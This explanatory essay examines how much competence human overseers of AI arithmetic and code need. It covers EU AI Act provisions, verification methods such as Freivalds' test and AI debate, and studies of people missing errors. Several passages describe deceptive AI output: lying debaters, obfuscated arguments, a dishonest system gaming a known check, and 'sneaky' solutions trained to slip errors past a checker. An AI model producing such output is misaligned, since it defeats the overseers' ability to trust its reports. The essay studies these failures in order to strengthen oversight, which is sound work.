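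Under Article 26(2), deployers of high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must give them the necessary support. The wording is the same in the earlier text, on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, and in the text as amended in July 2026, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. The paragraph does not specify how much competence is necessary or how a deployer should test for it.

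Neither article applies yet. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 in listed areas such as recruitment, credit assessment and education, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. Ordinary bookkeeping and website programming would usually fall outside both groups, so the articles will not cover many of the people who check AI arithmetic and code.

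Article 4, on AI literacy, is much broader. It has applied to providers and deployers of AI systems generally since 2 February 2025, but the Omnibus weakened it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) compares the old and new versions. Organisations previously had to take measures to ensure, as best they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff who work with AI. They must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, and the article expressly does not require them to guarantee any particular level for any individual. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) interprets this as a duty to document training and awareness programmes, but not to certify anyone's competence.

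The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gives two reasons: businesses and others had reported that a strict duty would not suit every kind of organisation, and data indicated that it was an extra burden, particularly for smaller companies. The final wording was a compromise. *Digital omnibus on AI the trilogue deal is done* (2026) explains that the negotiators rejected both the purely voluntary approach favoured by the Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the European Parliament's more prescriptive version.

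Even the old version of Article 4 would not have ensured that an overseer could check the work. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding needed to make informed use of AI and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. A bookkeeper could understand the risks of AI and still miss a wrong depreciation rate.

None of the three articles sets a measurable level of skill, such as finding eight out of ten seeded errors while rejecting no more than one correct output in 20. The technical standards that a European committee is preparing may give more detail. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the authorities will presume a company complies with the corresponding duties if it follows the published standards. For now, the law supports the idea that overseers of high-risk systems should be competent, but employers have to decide how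 competent they must be.

### Objections to a baseline

A minimum skill level set by today's tasks may be irrelevant to harder ones. Someone who approves a column of figures should be able to add, but that ability would be little help in judging a new method for aligning a superintelligence. The commenter who compared today's researchers to Bezzi's grandmother made a similar point. Osano's argument makes the problem worse, because if a task has no easy check, overseers need full competence in the task itself, and for the hardest tasks nobody may have it.

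People who favour a baseline can reply that nobody should delegate such a task until someone can check the result. Osano's rule has this consequence for students, and a university can enforce it by withholding AI from part of a course. The rule is harder to apply to a company whose competitors are delegating the same work. The reply also doesn't help someone who has to oversee the task anyway, which is the situation the commenter wanted to test.

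The other main objection is that competent overseers also fail when they lack time, information or authority. Passi and Singh argue that overseers can step in effectively only if they know what a system can do, see what it is doing and can control it. In their example, five AI agents had to find which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages and produced a log of 7,230 words, which an overseer reading 240 words a minute would need half an hour to read. The question takes little more than a list of birthplaces and a map, so more skill in geography would not reduce the reading time.

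Passi and Singh recommend that organisations assign oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and domain expertise to act on what they find. Otherwise, they warn, overseers become "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. Their evidence comes mainly from fieldwork in a laboratory and includes no comparison of skilled and unskilled overseers given different amounts of time, so it cannot show how much of the failure came from missing skill and how much from poor working conditions.

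Skill and time are also partly interchangeable. Ryo could see in moments from two lines on a graph whether the legs alternated, while a newcomer might need an afternoon with the data to work that out. A tight deadline therefore raises the minimum skill an overseer needs. But Ryo could also tell the newcomer in one sentence what to look for, and the newcomer could then make the check almost as fast. An advisor or a well-designed screen could provide the same guidance.

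In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and argued more broadly that they rely on people to do things that the available evidence suggests people cannot do. He thought such policies could be worse than useless, because a human overseer creates a false sense of security and makes it easier to adopt a faulty algorithm. Green proposed that an agency should first have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and then submit its case for public review and approval.

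Green's criticism applies to a competence requirement that nobody tests. If a company appoints a qualified accountant to approve AI-written accounts, her qualification reassures people whether or not she finds the errors. Someone who favours a minimum level of skill can accept this and agree that the company should measure what share of the errors she finds. The minimum would then depend on results in the job itself, and a qualification would be only a rough predictor of them.

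### Where the two views part

Under both views, an honest advisor should point out any slip he notices, and an overseer should be able to read what she approves. The views differ mostly on factual questions that experiments could help settle.

One question is how little skill a good check can require. If someone can devise a check that takes little skill to use and that few faulty outputs pass, the baseline can stay low even when the task is very hard. If good checks usually require the ability to do the work, it follows, as Osano concludes, that overseers need to be nearly as capable as the systems they oversee. Most calculations and programs are harder to check than an eigenvector but easier to check than the choice of a growth model.

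The case for a minimum of skill assumes that more skilled people catch a larger share of errors, but how much larger is also uncertain. Skilled overseers might still miss most faulty outputs, or catch more of them only by rejecting more correct ones. In either case, employers would gain little by demanding more skill, and Green's worry about false security would apply to experts as well.

The two sides disagree most directly about whether advisors can replace skill. An unskilled overseer with good advisors might do as well as a skilled one working alone, or might do no better than by accepting every output. The answer may depend on whether all advisors are honest, since a person who can follow an honest explanation may be just as easily persuaded by a dishonest one.

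Finally, overseers may lose the skill over time. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automating routine work erodes the skills people need to monitor it. If this holds for arithmetic and code, an overseer who meets the minimum when hired may fall below it after a few years of approving AI work.

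## How little skill a sound check can require

Checking is easier than doing when a short procedure can confirm an answer that took a long search to find. Someone who wants two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 may have to try one divisor after another. If an AI system proposes 83 and 97, a single multiplication is enough to check the answer. Osano's eigenvector is another example. A product or a column total is less convenient to check, because the obvious way is to redo the whole calculation.

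### Casting out nines

An overseer can check a long multiplication by casting out nines, a method the Indian mathematician Aryabhata II described in about 950. She adds up the digits of each factor and of the answer, repeating the step until each number is reduced to a single digit. She then multiplies the two factors' digits, reduces that product in the same way, and compares it with the answer's digit.

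Suppose an AI system reports that 4,738 × 627 = 2,970,726. The digits of 4,738 add up to 22, which reduces to 4, and those of 627 add up to 15, which reduces to 6. Since 4 × 6 = 24, which reduces to 6, a correct answer must also reduce to 6. The digits of 2,970,726 add up to 33, which reduces to 6, so the answer passes the check.

The method works because 10, 100, 1,000 and so on are each one more than a multiple of nine, so a number and its digit sum leave the same remainder when divided by nine. The two factors have the form 9m + 4 and 9n + 6, so their product is 24 more than a multiple of nine.

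If the system had reported 2,970,736, the digits would have added up to 34, which reduces to 7, and the overseer would have caught the error. But if it had reported 2,970,762, with the last two digits swapped, the answer would have passed, because changing the order of digits doesn't change their sum. The check misses every error that is a multiple of nine. These make up about one in nine random errors, but they include all swapped digits, which are a common mistake.

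A similar check with elevens catches the swap. The overseer starts from the right and alternately adds and subtracts the digits, which gives the remainder on division by 11. Because 627 is 57 × 11, the product must be a multiple of 11. For 2,970,762 the calculation is 2 − 6 + 7 − 0 + 7 − 9 + 2 = 3, so the answer is wrong. An answer that passes both checks is either right or off by a multiple of 99.

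The overseer only needs to add and subtract digits and multiply two small numbers, and she can use the method without knowing why it works. The method doesn't show whether 627 was the right price to multiply by. It also offers little protection against a dishonest system that has information about which check she uses, since the system could add 99 to the right answer and still pass.

### Freivalds' test

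Random choices can protect the overseer from a dishonest system. In 1977 the Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published a test for the product of two matrices, or rectangular tables of numbers. The usual way to calculate the entry in row i and column j of the product AB is to multiply each entry in row i of A by the matching entry in column j of B and add the results. This method takes a billion multiplications for two matrices that each have 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns.

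Suppose an AI system claims that AB = C. The overseer picks a list r of zeros and ones by tossing a coin for each entry. She multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r. If C is right, the two always agree. The three products take about three million multiplications for the large tables, so even ten trials take about 30 million.

Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the system's answer, C, has 51 as its last entry. If the coin tosses give r = (1, 0), A(Br) and Cr are both (19, 43), and the overseer misses the error. If they give r = (0, 1), A(Br) is (22, 50) but Cr is (22, 51), so the overseer knows that C is wrong.

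A wrong C passes one trial with probability at most one half, whatever the error. Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has at least one nonzero entry, d, in some row i and column j. C passes only if every entry of Dr is zero, including entry i, which equals d × rⱼ plus a sum s that depends on the other coin tosses. Suppose the overseer tosses for rⱼ last, so that s is already fixed. Entry i is then s if rⱼ = 0 and s + d if rⱼ = 1. Since d isn't zero, at most one of these values is zero, so the last toss has at least an even chance of exposing the error. The chance that a wrong C passes ten independent trials is at most 1/2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024.

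The proof does not depend on how the error arose, so the bound also holds for a system that is trying to deceive the overseer. But she must toss the coins after the system has committed to C. If it knew r in advance, it could choose a wrong C that agreed with AB on that list.

Freivalds' test reduces the labour of checking a matrix product more than it reduces the skill needed. Anyone who can multiply a matrix by a list of numbers can work out the whole product one column at a time, given enough time. The eigenvector check reduces the skill needed, because a student can use it without knowing how to find an eigenvector. Machines can easily supply labour, so checks that reduce the skill needed matter more for deciding how skilled an overseer must be.

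### Program checkers

Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, gave a general definition of such a check. Let π be a problem with a definite right answer π(x) for each input x, and let P be a program that is supposed to solve it. A checker for π is another program, which makes random choices and may run P on any inputs it likes. Given an input x and a whole number k, it must meet two conditions:

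- If P is right on every input, the checker reports "correct" with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ.
- If P is wrong on x, the checker reports "buggy" with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ.

If P is right on x but wrong on some other input, the checker may give either report. The checker therefore verifies only one answer, and a user has to run it again for the next. Blum and Kannan also wanted the checker to take much less time than solving the problem, so that it could not simply be a second program that solves it. Freivalds' test with k trials satisfies the definition.

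A checker can be useful even when the answer is "no" and there is no solution to substitute back. One of Blum and Kannan's examples is checking whether two networks, G and H, such as two wiring diagrams, are the same network with the connection points relabelled. Suppose P says they are different. The checker secretly tosses a coin to choose G or H, scrambles the labels of the chosen network, and asks P whether the result matches G. If the networks are different and P is reliable, P will answer "yes" exactly when the coin chose G. If they are the same, a scrambled G looks just like a scrambled H, so P's answer will match the coin only half the time. P will then pass ten rounds about once in a thousand attempts.

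Under this definition, P is a fixed rule that always gives the same answer to the same question. A chatbot that remembers earlier questions, or answers one question in two ways, does not fit. The right answer must also be precisely defined, as it is for the product of two matrices but not for a sensible forecast of household subscriptions.

### Settling a long computation by one step

In debate, a second AI system finds the place where the judge should look. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) illustrates this with the task of counting prime numbers, which have no divisors except 1 and themselves. The judge can test a single number but has no time to test them all.

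Suppose one debater, Alice, says there are seven primes up to 16. The right number is six. She must say how many are in each half of the range, and she claims four from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. The judge confirms that 4 + 3 = 7. Since the total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong too, and the other debater, Bob, picks the upper one. Alice now claims one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. Bob picks the range from 13 to 16, and Alice claims one prime in each pair. Bob then picks the pair 15 and 16. Alice must say which number is prime, and she says 15. The judge notices that 15 = 3 × 5, and Alice loses.

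The judge did four additions and tested one number. A range of about a million numbers would take 20 rounds of halving instead of four. If Alice had told the truth, her figures would have been right wherever Bob pointed, and she would have won.

Irving and colleagues proved that in an idealised version of debate, where both debaters play perfectly, a judge that is a polynomial-time algorithm can reach the right answer to any problem in the class PSPACE. The judge's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs an exponentially long time.

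Later work measured how little of the debate the judge has to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which Alice writes down the result of every step in a computation. Bob either accepts all the results or names one step whose result he says doesn't follow from its inputs, and the judge checks only that step. Each step is a simple logic gate, such as an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1.

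For a computation with S gates, the judge reads at most log₂S + 3 bits, or binary digits. Most of these bits identify the gate Bob has chosen, and the other three are the gate's two inputs and its output. The limit is therefore about 23 bits for a million gates and about 43 for a trillion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention around 20 bits for a million-bit input, however complex the problem, but under their proof the number can be higher when the computation has many more gates than the input has bits. Their result also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

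### What the judge must still be able to do

Someone who could not tell whether 15 is prime could not have judged Alice and Bob's debate. Irving and colleagues thought that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' ability would limit debate. They said that whether people are above this threshold is an empirical question.

The judge may not have to understand every word. Irving and colleagues imagined a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, which narrows to one inference in category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. Without the technical terms, the inference is roughly this: a thing is the partner of a certain object, there is only one such object, and it has only one partner, so there is only one such thing. Somebody who knows no category theory can see that the conclusion follows. Irving and colleagues expected readers to feel uneasy about this, and asked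 whether a debater could slip in a flawed statement that looked logical.

The judge also has to ignore what she already believes when deciding on the disputed step. People tend to rate an argument as valid when they like its conclusion (belief bias). Irving and colleagues suggested taking a majority vote of several judges, giving more weight to those who judge well, or training the judges. All these remedies raise the skill of the judge, so even the original case for debate allows for a minimum standard of skill.

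Irving and colleagues accepted that debate might fail when a disagreement can't be reduced to a step that anyone can check in isolation. The conclusion may rest on many pieces of weak evidence, or on a concept the judge can't grasp and can't handle by following a rule.

The final step in checking ordinary code can be very easy. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large pull request written by one AI system and criticised by another. The critic says that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input, and the first system traces the function step by step. The critic then disputes a step that calls a library, which is a collection of ready-made functions. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the company runs a different version. The judge only has to find out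 which version the company runs. Bezzi's grandmother could probably do that if someone showed her where to look, although she would also need to understand why the version decides the argument.

In the 2018 paper's only reported trial, the judge was an image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. With random pixels, it was right 59.4 per cent of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 74.4 per cent of the debates if the judge could still choose any of the ten digits, and 88.9 per cent if it only had to choose between two that the debaters had named in advance. The debaters could not lie about a pixel's colour, whereas a person judging a debate about code has to deal with false statements.

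### Flaws that nobody can find

Bob won the debate about primes because he could find the half of the range where Alice's count was wrong. Irving and colleagues stated the general assumption as "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and said that whether it holds in a particular setting is an empirical matter.

Debate fails in what researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain it with a very large number x that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test can show that x is not prime without revealing its factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. One debater, Alice, claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and x into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. She and her opponent, Bob, both know this is false, but Bob can't tell which range to dispute. If he guesses, she divides that range into ten smaller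 ones and he has to guess again, until they reach a single number. That number almost certainly doesn't divide x, so the judge does the division correctly and still declares Alice the winner.

This judge made no mistake and Bob was honest throughout, so neither more skill nor a more honest advisor would help. The problem is also practical, since Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that obfuscated arguments arose unprompted in earlier experiments with debate.

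One solution is to make Alice write out the whole argument in steps small enough to check. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proved in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) that an honest debater can then win with a polynomial amount of work, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The judge makes only a fixed number of human judgements, however long the computation is. A judge checking a legal contract would read a few sentences whether it had ten pages or a thousand.

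The theorem applies only if the AI systems can produce a complete chain of reasoning that people could check, given enough time and care. For a pull request, the author would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. The theorem would not help a system that reached a correct answer by intuition or by a method it could not put into words.

Prover-estimator debate, the protocol in the 2025 paper, doesn't need the full argument. Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a claim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. If exactly one of her ten claims is false and neither debater can tell which, Bob can give each a 90% chance of being true. Alice can't gain by challenging him, because she doesn't know where his estimates are wrong either.

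Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest Bob can, on average, keep a dishonest Alice from winning without using much more computing power than she does. An honest Alice can also win, but only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims can't change the conclusion's probability much. In their example, two thirds of the published studies of a drug find that it works. The argument is stable because a majority would still support the drug even if a few of those studies turned out to be flawed.

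The number ρ measures stability. If each smaller claim has at most probability ε of being changed, the conclusion has at most probability ρε of changing. The drug example has ρ = 4. Lower values are better because Alice's guaranteed margin of victory is only 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ after d rounds of breaking claims down. In a long calculation where every step must be right, splitting the work in half gives ρ = 2 each time. After 20 rounds the margin is about one in two million, and Bob would need an enormous amount of computing to keep a dishonest Alice below it.

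This is a serious limitation for arithmetic and code, where one wrong step often ruins the result. As a precaution, the protocol rejects unstable arguments, whether they are right or wrong. This protects the overseer's detection rate but raises the false alarm rate.

A check with a single AI system and no opponent faces a similar limit. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) objected that debate assumes two equally able systems, one of which is truthful. They designed checks for computations that rely on many human judgements but give the same result even if a small share of those judgements is wrong. Suppose an AI system sorts 10,000 receipts into business and private spending, and the conclusion changes only if more than 100 are sorted wrongly. If that many were wrong, an accountant who checked 300 receipts chosen at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at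 least one mistake.

If the conclusion depends on every receipt, she has to look at them all. Chen and colleagues cite other researchers' proof that, for essentially this reason, no efficient check of this kind can work for every computation. So it may take little work to check that business spending was well over half the total, but much more to check that it was £48,212.60.

### Tests and formal proofs of code

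Programmers already use an easy check called a unit test, which runs a small part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A test for a sorting program might give it 3, 1, 2 and check that the output is 1, 2, 3. The overseer can see whether the test passed without understanding the program.

She still has to judge whether the test checks for the right thing. A program that printed 1, 2, 3 for every input would pass this test. More tests would expose it, but tests, like clicking around an app, only cover the cases that somebody thought of.

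A proof assistant is a program that checks whether each step of a mathematical proof follows from the ones before. It can verify that code is correct for all possible inputs at once. Someone first writes a formal specification of what the code should do. An AI system can then search for a proof that the code meets it, and the overseer doesn't need to read the proof. In *Asking the Right Question*, Miranda (2026) proposed this division of labour for Lean, a widely used proof assistant, with Fermat's Last Theorem as the example. The proof is hundreds of pages long, but the theorem is a single short statement, and the person only has to check that the Lean version matches it.

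Writing a complete specification can be harder than it looks. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times.

Readers can also misunderstand the notation. Lean's natural numbers start at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0 when calculated with them. A bookkeeper might take "payments minus charges is at least zero" to mean that no account will ever be overdrawn. But if the amounts are natural numbers, Lean will accept a proof of that statement even for overdrawn accounts.

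Miranda wrote in a post that a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof, and that a person must still understand the statement, the definitions and the assumptions. Miranda also believed that checking a translation into Lean takes far less work than checking a proof. This is plausible for a famous theorem with a short statement, but a billing system's full specification might run to many pages of exceptions. Miranda argues from examples and doesn't measure how often people miss a faulty statement.

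### Faulty tests that experts approved

The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified shows how hard it is to judge tests. Each of its 500 problems is based on a real bug report or request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. An AI system sees the description and the existing code, and must write a change that passes tests it can't see. The tests came from the developers who solved the original problem. In 2024 OpenAI had expert software engineers review 1,699 candidate problems, three working independently on each, to remove those with unfair tests or unclear descriptions.

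Many faulty problems got through the screening for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of them, which OpenAI chose because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they found. The reviewers concluded that 59.4 per cent of the 138 problems had serious faults in the tests, the description or both.

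In 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One problem was to make a diagram tool take account of the types that programmers had marked in their code. The tests tried to load a function called "get_annotation", which wasn't named in the description, so a correct solution failed if it used another name. In a further 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for things that weren't requested in the description. One problem description covered only a single missing answer in a function for modular arithmetic, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three separate issues.

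The audited problems were not a random sample. If the rest of the benchmark had no such faults, about 16 per cent of all 500 problems would be faulty. Blaming the original developers is also a little unfair, because they wrote most of these tests to check their own changes, not to judge other people's. The 2024 reviewers had to decide whether each test matched the request, which is the task that formal methods and testing leave to an overseer. They were experts, and three of them looked at each problem, but they still approved dozens of faulty ones.

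Most of these faults made the tests reject good code. Accepting bad code is usually worse for oversight, and a second audit found some tests that did so. In February 2026 OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement benchmark. It later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30 per cent of that benchmark's tasks were broken too. Engineers reviewed the 286 of its 731 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged. They judged that the main fault in 9.4 per cent of all 731 tasks was that the tests covered too little, so an incomplete solution could pass.

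When AI agents audited the same tasks and a researcher made the final decision, that figure was only 4.1 per cent. OpenAI doesn't establish which figure is more accurate. The difference suggests that, even with AI help, deciding whether a test covers what somebody wanted still takes judgement.

### The skills that remain

Of the four abilities that Alex and Max needed, the ability to do the task is the one these methods make least necessary. A judge can settle a count of a million numbers without being able to count them, and a proof assistant can check a proof that its user could not have written. The methods also reduce checking to something small, such as one addition, one logic gate or the version number of a library.

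Sound checks can even replace some of the judgement needed to know where to look. In Freivalds' test, coin flips determine what to check, and in debate the opponent does. With the shifted labels on the fruit fly video, a second AI system could point to one frame, and an overseer who suspected nothing could see that a leg labelled as in the air was on the ground. But somebody has to arrange for the second system to examine the output, and that system has to be able to find the fault.

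Overseers still have to read the notation, and this may become harder. Someone who used to read a spreadsheet may now have to read a formal specification, in which an ordinary minus sign has an unfamiliar meaning. An advisor could translate the specification, but the overseer would then depend on the translation.

The overseer must also know what she wants, and no check can provide that knowledge. The bookkeeper knows that a branch closed in March, and the owner of the septic business knows which customers he expects to find in his app. A person may know the business well without being able to read code. It is harder to turn that knowledge into a test or a specification that leaves nothing out. An advisor can help by asking about odd cases, such as whether an empty list would be acceptable.

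Organisations need expertise even if the overseer doesn't, because someone has to design the check, prove that it works and make sure it runs. An earlier draft of the paper on prover-estimator debate had an error in its main theorem caused by its definition of stability. Three of the paper's authors later found and corrected the error, but a user who only followed the protocol would have had no way to notice it.

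All these results hold only if the person does the small remaining check correctly. Casting out nines shows that the answer 2,970,736 is wrong because its digits add up to 34. A tired bookkeeper who gets 33 instead will approve the answer and trust it more than if she had not checked it at all.

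## Whether people catch wrong arithmetic

Most people accept a wrong sum from a machine they trust, even when they could have worked out the answer themselves. In *When calculators lie*, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) tested this by giving undergraduates an on-screen calculator that showed wrong answers to certain problems. The students thought they were helping to test a tutoring program.

### The rigged calculator

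In the first experiment, 120 students had a calculator that added 15 per cent to the answers to two of six problems. A student who entered 1994 − 1942 saw 60 instead of 52, and one who divided 6,766 by 12 saw 648 instead of about 564. LaCour and colleagues counted a student as suspicious if she typed the calculation again or gave the right answer despite the display. Among those who used the calculator, 20 of 94 were suspicious of the subtraction and 8 of 109 of the division. Only four of the 120 mentioned doubts when asked for comments at the end.

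These figures probably overstate how many errors the students caught. A student who retyped the calculation saw the same wrong answer, and she was still counted as suspicious even if she then accepted it. False alarms were rare. Of another 120 students whose calculator worked properly, about 2 per cent retyped the subtraction and none retyped the division.

LaCour and colleagues then looked for an error that more people would notice. In pilot studies they added 30, 60, 90 and 120 per cent to the answers, and only the largest increase made much difference. With 120 per cent added, the subtraction came to 114, and 53 of 87 calculator users were suspicious. The division came to about 1,240, more than twice the right answer, but only 16 of 110 were suspicious.

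The calculator also made errors that broke basic rules of arithmetic. It gave −9 × −7 as −63, and 42 of 72 users were suspicious. It gave 0.5 × 0.9 as 3.45, although half of a number below one can't be more than one, and 26 of 99 were suspicious.

The larger error raised suspicion mainly when the problem described a familiar situation. Half the students saw the subtraction as bare numbers, and the other half had to work out the age in 1994 of a grandmother born in 1942. LaCour and colleagues compared the experiments and found that raising the error from 15 to 120 per cent had no significant effect on suspicion of the bare numbers but a large effect on suspicion of the word problems. The larger error made the grandmother 114, an age students could doubt without doing the subtraction.

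In a third experiment, students had a chance to win a $5 gift card if they scored high. They did better on the mathematics questions than earlier students had, but they were not significantly more likely to question the calculator.

Estimating the answer first would have exposed both wrong answers to the division. Since 7,200 divided by 12 is 600, 6,766 divided by 12 must be less than 600, which rules out both 648 and 1,240. But LaCour and colleagues cite earlier research in which students almost never made such estimates, and they did not test the effect of telling students to estimate. They only made the calculator wait four seconds before showing its answer, hoping that some students would start working it out in their heads. The delay had no detectable effect.

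Trusting a calculator is usually sensible, because calculators almost never malfunction. People may be warier of an AI system that they have seen make mistakes. But as AI systems become more reliable at arithmetic, their users, like these students, will have little experience of errors to prompt them to check.

### Learners with an unreliable tutor

Learners have more reason than most people to rely on an AI system because they ask it about things they don't yet know. A team led by Li at Stevens Institute of Technology built a chatbot that taught introductory statistics and programmed it to make some errors. Most learners struggled to detect the errors, even though they had reading materials and could search the Internet. The errors they missed harmed their learning.

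The learners could have looked up any of the chatbot's claims, but they would first have needed a reason to doubt it. Giving overseers more reference material does little to help them know when to check.

Prior knowledge may help partly by changing how people work with the AI. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) examined learners who used a language model while studying game theory and Python. In game theory, it measured how often they corrected the model's wrong answers and how often they failed to adopt its right ones. One participant, for example, adopted a wrong answer. The paper concluded that learning behaviour accounted for the advantage associated with learners' backgrounds. If that is right, people without such backgrounds might gain some of the advantage by adopting the same habits.

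### How the working is written

People find errors more easily in some solutions than in others, even when the mathematics is equally simple. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied this at OpenAI by asking 75 people to judge whether AI-written solutions to grade-school word problems were correct. The raters had 45 seconds for each solution, with no calculator or scratch paper, and made 15,983 judgements. Each rater saw about as many right solutions as wrong ones, so accepting every solution would have been correct about half the time.

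In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues started with a model that had learned from human-written mathematics. Human raters could reliably tell its right solutions from its wrong ones. The researchers then trained the model further, rewarding it only for correct final answers. It became much better at the problems, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. The raters took longer to judge them and made nearly twice as many errors as they had with the less heavily trained model. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model could not reliably solve, where an overseer is most needed.

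Another form of training, checkability training, kept the solutions readable. The checker was a small model trained with about a thousandth of the computing power used to train the large one. In each round, Kirchner and colleagues trained the small model to tell right solutions from wrong ones. They then trained the large model in two roles, rewarding it in the "helpful" role for correct solutions that the small model accepted and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that the small model accepted. They included the sneaky solutions in the small model's next round of training, so the same tricks stopped working.

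By the end of training, people judged the helpful solutions about as accurately as they had judged the original model's. However, the large model gained only about half as much mathematical ability as it had when trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax.

The sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch as training went on. One splits the cost of painting 1,150 square feet between two flatmates, with paint at $50 a gallon and each gallon covering 400 square feet. The solution gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 midway through a long, orderly explanation, then rounds up to four gallons. The correct figure is 2.875, so three gallons are enough and each flatmate owes $75, not $100. Anyone who can divide would recognise the error once shown it.

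However, the evidence that people missed more of these errors is weak. It comes from a pilot with ten raters, who saw the rounds in order over a month. They may have improved with practice or become tired, and Kirchner and colleagues describe the pilot as potentially flawed.

In the main experiment, the same people judged every kind of solution, so differences in their skill can't explain why some kinds were harder to check. An overseer whose arithmetic is good enough to check solutions written in one style may therefore fail with another. Kirchner and colleagues also left out four raters whose judgements were no better than chance. This is reasonable in a study of writing styles, but a company that appoints overseers without testing them may appoint people like those four.

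Training also became unstable and produced nonsense when the small model, which served as the checker, had only a ten-thousandth of the large model's computing power. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that a checker may be too limited to verify anything, which is the argument that overseers need baseline competence, applied to a machine. But they could not rule out poorly chosen training settings, and a checker as large as the model it checked also worked badly.

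All these models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and current systems are far better at mathematics, so an overseer today would be looking for rarer errors, usually in harder problems. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, have since tried to avoid the legibility tax by dividing the work between two models. One solves the problem, and the other rewrites the solution to make it easier to check, keeping the same answer. On a set of school problems, the solver alone scored 57.0 per cent, the pair scored 56.9 per cent, and Kim and Lee's version of the earlier method scored 22.3 per cent.

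Kim and Lee used small, old models and did not test the rewritten solutions on people. The rewriting model is supposed to preserve wrong answers, which were about 43 per cent of the total in their study. The method will help overseers only if people can spot the mistakes in clearly written versions of those wrong answers.

### Trained people who know they are looking for errors

Spreadsheet inspectors, unlike the students with the rigged calculator, know to look for errors, but they still miss many. In *Thinking is Bad* (2008), Ray Panko reviewed research on inspection and found that people working alone catch only 50 to 60 per cent of the errors in software and spreadsheets. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) gives a lower estimate of 20 to 40 per cent for a lone inspector, based on records of commercial code inspections. Commercial programs and experimental spreadsheets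 may differ in difficulty, but even by the higher estimate, a lone inspector misses at least 40 per cent of errors.

Teams catch more errors than individuals do. *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) reports that a group checking a spreadsheet cell by cell will catch about 80 per cent of the errors, and that ordinary care does not reduce errors to an acceptable level. *Thinking is Bad* attributes nearly all of a team's advantage to the kinds of error that individuals find hardest to catch.

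If three people each caught 55 per cent of the errors independently, only about 9 per cent would escape all three. Teams miss about twice that many, probably because some errors are hard for everyone to see. Adding a second or third overseer therefore helps less than this calculation suggests.

Inspection is also slow. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* recommends covering no more than about 100 lines of code an hour, since faster inspectors find fewer errors. At that pace, the bookkeeper who has an hour to approve 200 rows would need two hours. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) adds that inspectors should know the material extremely well before they start. It reports that a round of team inspection under these conditions usually finds 60 to 80 per cent of errors.

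An employer who required every overseer to find eight out of ten seeded errors would be asking one person to match a good team. Few people could do that with this kind of material, whatever their qualifications, so the employer would need to provide more inspectors, automatic checks or an easier format.

### Teachers who let a harsh mark stand

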